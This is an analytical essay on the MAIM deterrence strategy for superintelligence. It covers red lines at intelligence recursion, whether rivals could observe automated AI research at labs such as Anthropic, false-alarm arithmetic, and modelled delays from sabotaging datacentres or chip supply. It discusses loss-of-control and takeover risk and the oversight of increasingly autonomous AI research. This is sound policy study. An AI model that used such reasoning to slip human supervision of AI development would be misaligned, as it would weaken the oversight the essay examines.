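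Inspections would help states tell a dangerous AI project from a datacentre that runs chatbots. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage gives governments leverage to secure inspections, because a developer with nothing to hide could admit inspectors to avoid an attack. It cites the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed flights over other countries' territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. AI facilities are harder to inspect because a human inspector might learn valuable secrets. The paper suggests that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was complying, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

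Joint off-switches get the least explanation. They appear in a sentence that sorts the tools for maintaining MAIM by what they do and by whether a state uses them alone.

| | Alone | Jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what a project is doing | Espionage | Verification |
| Stopping a project | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

A joint off-switch would presumably let the participating governments halt a project by an agreed procedure, without breaking into it. *Superintelligence Strategy* separately proposes chips that stop working unless a trusted authority regularly renews their permission. These are meant as a defence against smuggling, but a similar mechanism might serve as a joint off-switch if two governments shared the authority. The paper doesn't specify who would be allowed to use the switch, or what would stop a state from building a second facility without one.

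Finally, the arrangement assumes that states behave rationally. An extremist group with a large stock of chips might not care about threats, so Hendrycks and colleagues consider controls on chip smuggling part of maintaining deterrence.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The Center for AI Safety newsletter compares MAIM to MAD, under which no state attempts a nuclear first strike "for fear of retaliation". Similarly, a state that attempts a bid for AI dominance under MAIM "risks triggering a response from its competitors". However, MAIM deters the pursuit of a technology rather than a nuclear attack.

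Hendrycks and colleagues compare the two situations side by side. In both, they label mutual disarmament and any attempt by one side to win outright as unstable, and only mutual vulnerability as stable. They add that MAIM would give the nuclear powers another shared vulnerability but would not replace MAD, since those powers could still destroy each other.

Under MAD, however, a government retaliates after a nuclear attack that it knows has happened, while a government that sabotages an AI project must act before the project is complete, based on a forecast of what it will become. If the forecast is wrong, the government has attacked a great power needlessly.

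The threatened harm is also much smaller. MAD is pure deterrence by punishment because it threatens a country's existence, while a maiming attack at the lower end of the ladder might set a company back some months. The smaller harm makes the threat easier to carry out, but also easier for a determined developer to accept. Whether it would deter anyone in practice is disputed.

Nuclear deterrence is also more certain. Another commenter on the LessWrong post noted that a nuclear attacker can't hit every silo and submarine, so it knows the other side will retaliate. No one can be as sure that an AI project will remain easy to disable, because cybersecurity may improve or developers may learn to work with fewer datacentres. On this reading, the restrictions on fortification and the inspections are meant to get as close as possible to the assurance that nuclear weapons provide by themselves.

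In some ways a maiming attack has more in common with US plans in the early 1960s to stop China's nuclear programme than with MAD. Hendrycks and colleagues mention those plans as evidence that leaders consider drastic measures when they fear a rival's rise. But the United States chose to let China test its bomb, and the nuclear balance became stable because the rising powers completed their weapons, whereas stability under MAIM would depend on nobody completing the equivalent project.

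### The change of wording in 2025

Hendrycks and colleagues have described what rivals would do in several ways. In the executive summary of March 2025, they wrote that states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the revised version of 14 April, they wrote instead that such states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence".

The revision replaces an attack with the threat of one and states the threat's purpose. It also narrows the target from "competing" projects, which could include almost any rival's work, to "destabilizing" ones, which endanger other states. Both changes bring the summary closer to deterrence theory, in which a threat succeeds when nobody has to carry it out.

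The April version of *Superintelligence Strategy* does not soften the language everywhere. Its abstract still says that a bid for dominance is "met with preventive sabotage by rivals", and its main text says that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects". The softer language also predates April. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the authors' TIME article from the week of the paper's release, said that rivals "might turn to threatening sabotage rather than cede power". The Center for AI Safety newsletter predicts that rivals would "threaten or employ" sabotage, while the center's page urging policymakers to adopt the strategy refers to "the threat of preventive sabotage".

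The paper had used both kinds of language from the start, so the April revision should not be read as a retreat. The wording varies because a threat of sabotage deters only if the target believes that sabotage would follow, so the paper has to include a prediction of attacks to explain why attacks would be rare. A foreign ministry that read the abstract might still expect to be attacked, while one that read the revised summary might expect a warning first.

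### How the standoff is supposed to end

Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to postpone superintelligence while governments and companies put less dangerous AI to work, but they don't want it to last for decades. *Against racing to AGI* similarly distinguishes MAIM from a race because mutual deterrence slows both sides down, even though each is trying to slow the other.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that several pressures would then push states towards cooperation. Countries that wanted more capable AI would have a reason to accept inspection, because a developer that could prove its project was safe would be less likely to be attacked. As AI made countries richer, leaders would have more to lose from conflict and more to gain from trade, so relations might improve.

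In those calmer conditions, states could begin a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision. They would agree in advance on how to share the benefits and would tolerate only a low risk of losing control. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping that risk near Compton's three in a million. People would have to inspect the work as it progressed, which would slow it greatly. The project would still aim at superintelligence, but no single state would own the result.

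This ending has an advantage over the entente strategy, because China would help supervise the project instead of waiting for a victorious coalition to keep its promises. But it doesn't fully solve the commitment problem. Once superintelligence existed, whoever had the most influence over it might be able to ignore the agreement, and the other states might no longer be able to sabotage the system. The supervisors would therefore have to settle who controlled it while each of them could still stop the project.

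Governments might have limited time to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI development may eventually need less computing power and fewer large sites, and they hope AI-run inspections would help in that case. Sabotage would probably become harder as projects got smaller and easier to hide, so the threat meant to get governments to negotiate could weaken before they reached an agreement.

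## Whether a rival could tell when to act

A government that threatens to disable dangerous AI projects has to recognise one in time. That depends on observability, or how much outsiders can learn about a project's work and progress. It also depends on having a red line, a stated or understood threshold that would trigger a response if crossed.

A useful red line needs a sign that a foreign intelligence service can see early enough for its government to check it, decide and act. Ordinary AI work must not set off that sign. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe the timing problem in terms of breakout time, which is how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Rivals have to detect the attempt and respond within that time. In the MIRI essay *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis adds that a state must be unable to get what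 its rivals fear without crossing the line, and that the rivals must be able to tell that state clearly where the line is.

These requirements conflict. A line drawn early catches a lot of harmless work, and one drawn late may leave no time to respond.

### What an intelligence service could see

Barnett and Scher think a rival can probably judge the size of a training run at present, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. An intelligence service could photograph the datacentre, estimate its power supply and track chip purchases, often well before training began.

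A rival would have more trouble working out what the chips were for. Jason Ross Arnold gives an example in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, an online publication that Hendrycks edits. American analysts see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Analysts can also underestimate a rival's progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, with much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models required, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Barnett and Scher also worry that a little further training of an existing model might produce a dangerous capability, with very little for outsiders to notice.

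Something similar may already have happened at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. A foreign service that watched only for unusually large training runs would have had no reason to notice the acceleration.

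A government could instead watch capability scores and act when a rival's AI reached a set level in cyberattack or AI research, for instance. It could test any model the rival released. But the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the acceleration is visible only when analysts count these internal models.

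Stealing the internal scores would help a rival, but it still couldn't be sure when to act. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice. Scores can also rise for innocent reasons. Abecassis observes that a model designed to be the best at programming will probably be better at AI research too, so a threshold meant for one would catch the other. Even the developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can keep improving it after the main training run.

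A declared programme would be a poor trigger for sabotage, even though anyone can see it, possibly years before it produces anything. The American plans of 2024 and 2025 showed that talk of dominance may describe ordinary industrial policy, so a rival that acted on words alone could easily attack a project that posed no threat. It would also overlook a company that was automating its research without any government announcement. And a state could avoid triggering an attack by keeping quiet, which would leave its project unchanged and its rivals less well informed.

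Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to draw the line at the start of an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks described in a post on X, quoted by Abecassis, as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Of these thresholds, this is the closest to the actual danger. A spy inside the company might well notice it, but satellites would be much less useful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mentions that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated AI agents for 88 hours on a famous mathematics problem. From outside the building, that would probably look much the same as 10,000 agents designing OpenAI's next model.

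### Too late or too fast

Abecassis argues that a government that waits for a recursion to begin before acting is acting at the last possible moment. Permitted uses of AI, such as software development without human help, may be only a short step from a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. Some researchers also find it plausible that a recursion would end before any outsider identified it. Abecassis considers it practically impossible for a rival to monitor precisely enough and respond quickly enough to act in time.

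He also thinks a developer could approach the line so gradually that no single step would justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Delaney describes how the United States might do this by slowly increasing its computing capacity and the size of its training runs, so that China never saw a clear break. Slow progress is compatible with a sudden recursion, because a project could creep towards the line for years and then cross it quickly.

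Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. Nobody has observed a recursion, so this is a dispute between forecasts. Even if they are right, rivals would need some of that time to confirm the evidence, agree on a response and work up the escalation ladder. Two years would be long enough for that, but three months might not be.

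Their second answer is that if the line does turn out to be too close to superintelligence, the inspections and other transparency measures that MAIM recommends could help states commit to earlier thresholds with wider safety margins. Abecassis considers this circular. The threat of attack is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but without inspections the threatening state can't tell whether the rival has crossed the line. It might instead have to threaten assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, and states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

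The problem isn't completely circular, because governments already spy on each other and can see large datacentres. They could start with a crude line based on chips and refine it as they learned more. Abecassis recommends earlier lines like this, at advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of compute in datacentres. These would be much easier to monitor, but a lot of useful AI work would also cross them, and he accepts that the world would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

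### Missed warnings and false alarms

Arnold argues more broadly that poor visibility makes both kinds of error more likely. A government might miss a powerful new model design and let its rival reach superintelligence first, or it might mistake normal activity for a threat and start a needless conflict. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites, so there is a lot to watch. Chinese companies publish many of their models openly, but Arnold expects their laboratories to be harder to infiltrate. Either government might also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

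More spying wouldn't necessarily reduce tensions, because an agent who monitors a project can also steal its secrets, and the target can't tell which the agent came to do. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side fears the other is about to attack because it believes a breakthrough is near. Each then has a reason to attack first, even if neither is close to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but argue that the race to superintelligence would cause them with or without MAIM. That is a fair reply, and the talks and verification they propose would probably reduce the number of mistakes. But a doctrine that makes sabotage the expected response to a warning also makes each remaining mistake more dangerous.

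A simple calculation shows how common such mistakes could be. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that 5 per cent of the projects an intelligence service suspects are near a breakthrough, and that its warning system is right 90 per cent of the time, both for projects that are close and for projects that aren't. Out of 1,000 assessments, the results would be:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
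|---|---|---|---|
| Near a breakthrough | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not near a breakthrough | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 warnings are true, even though the system is quite accurate, because harmless projects far outnumber dangerous ones. A government that struck on every warning would attack about two harmless projects for every dangerous one, and would still miss a tenth of the dangerous ones.

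A frightened government might still act on the warning. In the earlier illustration of a declining state, a one-in-three chance of a collapse in power was enough to justify a war with losses of 1, but not one with losses of 3. By that rough standard, leaders might reasonably order a limited attack with small expected losses after a single warning, even knowing that they were probably wrong, but should hold back from an attack with large expected losses.

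A government could also wait for a second warning. If it came from a fully independent source with the same accuracy, about 81 per cent of the projects that set off both warnings would be dangerous. But the government would miss 19 per cent of the dangerous projects instead of 10, and would lose time. A second report based on the same stolen document as the first would add very little.

Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. A service that assessed one harmless project four times a year for five years would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming that its errors were independent. A policy of striking on warning would therefore probably lead to an attack on that project eventually.

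A declared bid affects the starting probability of 5 per cent. If analysts gave a project that openly sought dominance a 20 per cent chance of being near a breakthrough, they would calculate that about seven in ten warnings were true. But analysts who treated a statement of aims as evidence of progress would trust their warnings more than they should.

### Whether the line has to be precise

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs an exact, published threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. Laws that rely on vague words such as "reasonable" still restrain people. Delaney makes the same point about Russian aircraft that enter NATO airspace. Nobody has spelled out exactly when one would be shot down, but Russia would probably be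 bolder if it knew that none ever would be.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. They expect governments to clarify their lines through continuing talks. If the talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja think the developer would learn from an early, mild act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

Ambiguity can make a cautious government keep its distance. But in both of these examples, the two sides would know what had happened, because a power outage is obvious and radar would detect the aircraft. They would be unsure only about the response. With AI, the rival may not know what the project has done, and the developer may not know what the rival believes. If the rival reacts to a mistaken intelligence report of something that never happened, the developer could not have prevented that reaction by being cautious.

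### How sharp the line looks in 2026

No company is publicly known to have reached intelligence recursion, but the figures that Pistillo and colleagues collect suggest that much of the progress towards it has already been made. About 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic's own AI, Claude, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research that month, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise and approve the result. Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the research it measured, and people still set the overall direction and made the most consequential decisions.

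Progress can also speed up well before AI is fully autonomous. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk assessment for overlooking this possibility. If a rival mainly fears falling behind, it may see enough of a threat to act when a laboratory doubles its pace with people still in charge, and a red line at full autonomy would not cover that case.

A line based on speed is no easier to apply. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how close the judgement was. Anthropic's public report in August described the acceleration of its research as "not yet by a factor of 2".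 The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 barely affects how dangerous a project is, but it could determine whether a government attacks if the government tied its decision to such a threshold. That government would be relying on a number that even reviewers with confidential data couldn't determine precisely. METR noted that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to read it.

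A spy could get a far more alarming picture. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that each of its engineers was producing eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An intelligence service that stole the poll results without METR's caveats might tell its government that Anthropic was moving six times as fast as METR believed.

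Companies could publish more, but information that might reassure a rival government could also help it catch up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders struggle to judge how fast laboratories are progressing. He defended the redactions partly because the details could show other developers how to go faster.

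This evidence comes mainly from one company, and it concerns the approach to recursive self-improvement, which so far looks gradual. The last stage could still be abrupt. Pistillo and colleagues explain that as AI takes over more of the work, the steps left to people hold up the rest, so automating each one speeds up research more than automating the one before. Anthropic has reported that Claude spends around 80 per cent of the time in its working sessions waiting for a person. AI companies expect to automate the rest of the process in 2027 or 2028.

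If they do, the final change may be a decision to let AI agents choose the research and approve the results, which requires no new datacentre or bigger training run. It might not show even in a company's own averages, because agents could be running one line of research alone while people remained involved in most of the others. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report such cases to the American government. If those reports were confidential, the Chinese government would still have to guess when a laboratory had handed research over to agents.

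## How much delay sabotage could buy

Suppose the Chinese government correctly guessed when an American laboratory would hand its research over to AI agents, and disrupted the laboratory shortly before that. Whether the attack was worth the risk would depend on how long the laboratory took to recover.

### Stopping a project and delaying it

The MIRI essay on MAIM observes that any plan to prevent superintelligence by force assumes a successful attack would keep it from being built. Delaney sets a lower bar and counts a six-month delay as a success.

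Sabotage can't undo some kinds of progress. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 advanced chips, while the finished model can run on a few. The leading openly published models take up only about a terabyte, so a developer could keep spare copies almost anywhere. He also considers progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse. He thinks governments would probably have to restrict research as well as hardware to hold AI back for more than a few months, and an attack on a datacentre can't restrict research.

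A rival that fears domination also cares about the size of the lead. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three. The think tank CNAS (2025) expected the gap to widen, because the country with more compute can train better models and run more experiments. An attack that set American developers back six months would put China ahead if the gap were three months, but would leave it eight months behind if the gap were 14.

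### Three kinds of attack

| Kind of attack | Likely delay | Visibility | How the target adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert or cyber disruption | Unknown, and often temporary | Low at first | Quickly, by fixing flaws and tightening security |
| Attacks on datacentres | Short, unless the attacker keeps going | Obvious | By installing new chips and pooling the surviving ones |
| Attacks on chip supply | Longest, if they come early | Obvious, with effects in many countries | Slowly, because new plants take years to build |

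Covert disruption is the cheapest option and the hardest to predict. Past cyberattacks on infrastructure, including Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid, mostly did temporary damage. Cyberattacks also become less effective once the target knows about them, as happened with Stuxnet. After a few serious incidents, AI companies would probably disconnect their most sensitive computers from outside networks and vet employees more closely, so later attacks might work much less well than the first.

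A saboteur might gain more time by making a government distrust its AI than by breaking the computers. Delaney suggests that China could tamper with American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then hesitate to use the resulting systems for the sensitive military work on which a decisive advantage would depend. A false claim would take China little effort, but the developer might need months to become confident that nothing was wrong. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) raises a similar worry about hardware, warning that a national project built from today's supply chain could have hidden Chinese components deep inside its datacentres.

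A rival could also try to slow construction without damaging anything. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes information campaigns that would amplify local anger at datacentres and at the power and water projects that serve them. Many objectors have their own reasons, so it would be hard to tell how much delay such a campaign had caused.

AI may remove the main weakness of cyber sabotage, which is that its effects wear off. A system that found flaws and coordinated attacks by itself could disrupt many sites at once, and might find new flaws as fast as defenders fixed the old ones. But defenders can use the same systems to search their own software for flaws first. Wildeford thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that large advances in AI-assisted attack or defence could change this.

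These advances probably won't help both countries equally. A state that leads in AI should have better tools for both attack and defence, so the rival with the strongest motive for sabotage would have the weaker ones. But the attacker needs only one way in, while the defender has to protect suppliers, power systems and staff as well as its own software. A developer might also use AI to find thousands of flaws and still take months to repair them all.

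### A model of strikes on compute

The most detailed estimate for physical attacks comes from a model published in 2026 of how much later the United States or China would reach a given level of AI if an attacker destroyed some of that country's compute.

The author sets that level in terms of effective compute, which is the amount of computing available multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed for some result, effective compute doubles. The author takes the growth of the world's AI compute from a published forecast, and each country's share and its distribution among sites from data on known datacentres. China's share of the world total falls from about 14 per cent at the start to 9 per cent by the time of an attack, because the author expects tighter controls on chip imports, smuggling and remote access. To estimate how fast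 algorithms would improve with a given amount of compute, the author uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Removing compute from the projection gives a slower timeline, and the delay is the difference between the two timelines.

The minimal strikes hit either the largest datacentres or the chip supply chain. Destroying between 50 and 90 per cent of a country's current compute causes little delay. Attacking chip production causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. Only a handful of plants make and package the most advanced chips, and the author thinks losing them would probably remove more than 90 per cent of future compute for years.

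**Medium strikes** combine the two. They don't make the peak delay much longer, but they remain useful until later in the project, because a country that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones.

In **maximal strikes**, the attacker destroys 90 per cent of the target's existing compute and then, indefinitely, 90 per cent of whatever the target adds each month. This works much better than a single attack because each further loss hurts research more as compute approaches zero. But it would also mean bombing a nuclear power every month for years.

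The author estimates that, overall, physical attacks would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence never caused a delay of more than three years. By a conservative count, the attacker would have to destroy several dozen targets to cause a delay of several years.

The target could also recover much of the lost time by pooling its surviving chips. In the model, the government gives 90% of them to the leading laboratory, which stops serving customers and uses all its chips for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium strike. After a lighter attack on chip supply alone, the leading laboratory could end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked. The author imagines China blockading Taiwan to slow American AI, and frightening Washington into creating a stronger project than the one China had feared.

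An attack could leave the leading laboratory with more compute than before if its country pools the surviving chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one study estimates that a single company may own between 10 and 40 per cent of the world's datacentre AI chips. Suppose that the leading laboratory has a quarter of its country's compute, an attack destroys half of the national total, and the country gives the laboratory nine-tenths of what remains. The laboratory would then have 45 per cent of the original total, almost twice what it had before. If the attack destroyed 90 per cent, the laboratory would have 9 per cent of the original total with pooling, compared with 2.5 per cent if every owner kept its own surviving chips.

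### Why the damage fades

Destroying 90 per cent of a country's AI compute would matter so little because most of the chips the project will eventually use don't exist yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI found in 2026 that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. The following figures are an illustration, separate from the strike model. They apply that rate to one country, set its compute on the day of the attack at 1, and assume that chips never wear out.

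| | Compute after 12 months | Compute after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| 90 per cent of existing compute destroyed | 2.4 | 9.9 |
| New supply cut by 90 per cent | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Both | 0.3 | 1.1 |

A country that lost 90 per cent of its chips but kept receiving new ones on schedule would regain its original level in about six and a half months. Two years after the attack, it would be less than a month behind where it would otherwise have been. Cutting the supply of new chips does far more damage, and a country that suffered both attacks would be about 23 months behind for as long as the shortage lasted.

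That last figure fits a rule of thumb in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The essay equates a tenfold difference in compute with a lead of one to two years. Both estimates are crude, but they suggest that the strike model's range of one to five years is at least the right order of magnitude.

Better algorithms also reduce the effect of an attack. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A laboratory that had lost nine-tenths of its chips would need a little over two years of such progress at the slow end, or less than seven months at the fast end, to regain its old abilities without new hardware. An attack would also slow this progress, because researchers use chips to test their ideas, but it wouldn't erase what they had already learned. The strike model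 accounts for this slowdown.

Milder sabotage, which halts the research but leaves the chips alone, faces a related problem. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses voluntarily while its compute keeps growing. If compute grows at a rate γ, a pause of δ months that begins in month z costs the laboratory this much research capacity:

e^(γ(z+δ)) − e^(γz)

The laboratory must make up that capacity before reaching any later milestone, but it catches up quickly because it resumes with more compute than it had when it stopped. An involuntary pause would work the same way if the existing chips survived and new ones kept arriving.

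*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a related model and an AI Futures Project estimate that a laboratory at full speed would need 18 months to get through its "takeoff", the period that ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. With that figure and a seven-month doubling time, a six-month interruption at the very start would delay the end of takeoff by only about 1.3 months, while the same interruption after a year would delay it by 3.7 months. To gain Delaney's six months, an attacker would therefore have to interrupt the work for longer than six months or do so right at the end.

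Delaying research through sabotage could backfire on an attacker whose main fear is loss of control. The AI Futures Project, cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, warns that if compute sat unused under an international agreement, a very fast takeoff could follow when the agreement ended. Sabotage that stopped research while chips piled up could have the same result, leaving people less time to notice problems once the work resumed.

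### Early attacks and late ones

An attack on chip supply helps the attacker most if it comes early, while the project still depends on chips that have not yet been made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a chip plant typically takes three to five years to build, so the shortage could be long. In the strike model, though, the benefit flattens out around the time powerful AI systems begin to appear, because by then the target has installed most of the chips it needs.

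Early attacks on nuclear programmes also rested on weak evidence, but the problem is worse for a chip plant because it supplies many customers. An early attack would damage AI development even in countries with no plans to dominate anyone.

An attacker that waits gets better evidence but has worse options. It could interrupt the research, which causes a longer delay if done late, but it would have to get past a laboratory that might be expecting sabotage. It could instead attack dozens of datacentres. If it waited until the laboratory had trained a model that could automate AI research, Barnett's point about copies would apply, because the surviving chips might be enough to run the model and improve its successors.

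### How far to trust the estimates

The strike model assumes that the defender keeps building at the planned rate whatever happens. Its author acknowledges that this may be wrong, since few investors or insurers would want to back a datacentre that might be the next target. If private money disappeared and the government didn't replace it, even a small attack could cause a long delay. A government that considered AI vital to its survival might well pay, but it would first have to find the money and pass the necessary laws.

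The model also leaves out the effects of an attack on researchers. Some might resign afterward, or refuse to work at a site that a foreign power had threatened to bomb. New security rules could exclude the many Chinese nationals who work in American laboratories. An attack could also draw in talented people if they came to see the work as a war effort. The author modeled only attacks on compute and doesn't claim to know how these effects would change the total delay.

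Pooling may be less effective than the model suggests. Chips scattered among different owners and sites don't necessarily make a good research cluster. Businesses and government agencies would also lose AI services they depended on. The transfer could take months of legal and technical work, during which the laboratory would be short of compute.

These omissions mostly suggest that a real attack would cause more delay than the model predicts. But it could also cause less, because the model takes the share of compute destroyed as given and doesn't allow for missed targets or sites that the attacker doesn't know about. Past attacks on nuclear programmes often failed for those reasons.

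The borrowed forecasts could be wrong in either direction. If the chip supply grew more slowly, replacements would take longer to arrive, and an attack on datacentres would cause a longer delay. If algorithms improved faster, the delay would shrink. Barnett's range of 3 to 60 times a year shows how little experts agree on even the past rate. The author's conclusion that a determined state would eventually succeed also depends on AI speeding up its own development. Without that feedback, repeated chip losses might hold a state back for much longer.

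A year of delay after an attack might also be less useful than an ordinary year. The target would have reason to put its AI work under military control and move it to hidden sites, which would make inspections harder to arrange. An attacker hoping to gain time for safety research might find that the target used it to build weapons and defences. Two governments that agreed to slow down could make much better use of the same year.

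### Defences and what they cost

Recent evidence on the concentration of AI computing power supports the MAIM paper's claim that protecting an AI project, for instance by burying its datacentre, would be prohibitively slow and expensive. Barnett wrote in August 2026 that relatively few large datacentres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance. The sites are also becoming very large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that OpenAI's planned Stargate datacentre would need 1.2 gigawatts of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and that Meta's in Louisiana should exceed 2 gigawatts.

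Instead of burying the entire industry, a government might protect one site big enough to continue the most important work and accept the loss of the rest. When the Washington think tank CSIS published *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips. A bunker for that many chips would have been a huge project, but perhaps a feasible one. However, *Securing the AGI Laurel* projects that a single frontier model will require millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. A bunker designed for today's needs could be too small before it was finished, unless better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed faster than more ambitious models increased it.

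Wildeford argues that developers could instead train a model across many sites, or move the work when one site was destroyed. American companies are already building power and network connections between datacentres in different regions, mainly to get enough electricity. Each additional site would make a physical attack larger and more provocative, but it would also give spies and hackers more places to get in, and distant sites are harder to run than one large cluster. Barnett treats distributed training as a way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, so a country that perfected it for protection might later be unable to monitor its own developers.

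Tighter security would work best against covert sabotage. AI developers' security seems to be weak partly out of habit, and *America's Superintelligence Project* criticises their "move fast and break things" culture. It also says that bringing vulnerable supply chains back to the United States would take years, and that Taiwan still does most of the fabrication and packaging of AI chips. A company could isolate its systems and vet its staff much sooner, but its researchers would share less and work more slowly.

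Delaney notes that even a successful US defence might take enough time and money to let China catch up. A believable threat could produce some delay without any attack, because the developer would be digging tunnels and screening employees instead of training models. The MAIM authors seem right that full protection is out of reach for now, but partial protection might cut a delay from years to months. Delaney advises those who want the United States to race to favour hardened sites and distributed training, and those who prefer MAIM to favour remote datacentres and avoid security level 5, the standard meant to keep out the most capable states.

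### The United States and China

The United States and China are far from equally able to delay each other's AI, although MAIM is supposed to be mutual. The strike model's author considers a disabling American attack on Chinese AI very difficult and a Chinese attack on American AI almost infeasible. China would have to destroy many more targets, because the United States has much more compute, and China's armed forces are less able to operate far from home.

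An attack on chip supply would delay China's AI projects as well as America's. Chinese companies depend heavily on Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled, and many of these chips come from the same supply chain that American laboratories use. If the United States responded by striking Chinese datacentres, China could end up further behind than before.

The United States has less need to attack while it is ahead, but China could still be a threat with fewer chips. CSIS found that China probably had enough to match the scale of the leading American training runs. To do so, it would have to concentrate a large part of its supply on one project. That project would be easier for the United States to find and disable than a similar American one would be for China, which has several large American laboratories to worry about.

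China therefore has the strongest reason to fear an American bid but the weakest means of stopping it by force. Its best options are probably theft and cyber sabotage, where distance matters less and it has a lot of experience, but nobody has shown that these could hold back a leading laboratory for years. A nuclear power with no AI industry might calculate differently, because it would have no datacentres to lose. The strike model's author suggests that the leader of such a country might threaten both the American and Chinese projects to gain more time to negotiate.

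## Whether the threat would deter or provoke

A nuclear power with no AI industry could threaten both the American and Chinese projects, but it would gain time to negotiate only if the developers took the threat seriously and slowed down. They might instead carry on, hide the work, hurry to finish it or attack first.

### Denial by attacking

MAIM relies mostly on deterrence by denial, since the developer is supposed to give up because it expects its project to fail. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis gives the more familiar example of arming an ally to make an invasion less likely to succeed. Drawing on research by Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist and critic of MAIM, he points out that credible denial is often more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate.

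Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) may be less stable than deterrence by arming an ally. The ally's new weapons do nothing until somebody invades, whereas a state can stop a rival from building superintelligence only by damaging something in the rival's country. The rival will probably treat that as an attack, whatever the saboteur intended.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear retaliation in this way. They call it pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison supports both sides. Years of sabotage and threats of bombing did not deter Iran from enriching uranium and getting close to a weapon, but it had not built one when the 2025 strikes began.

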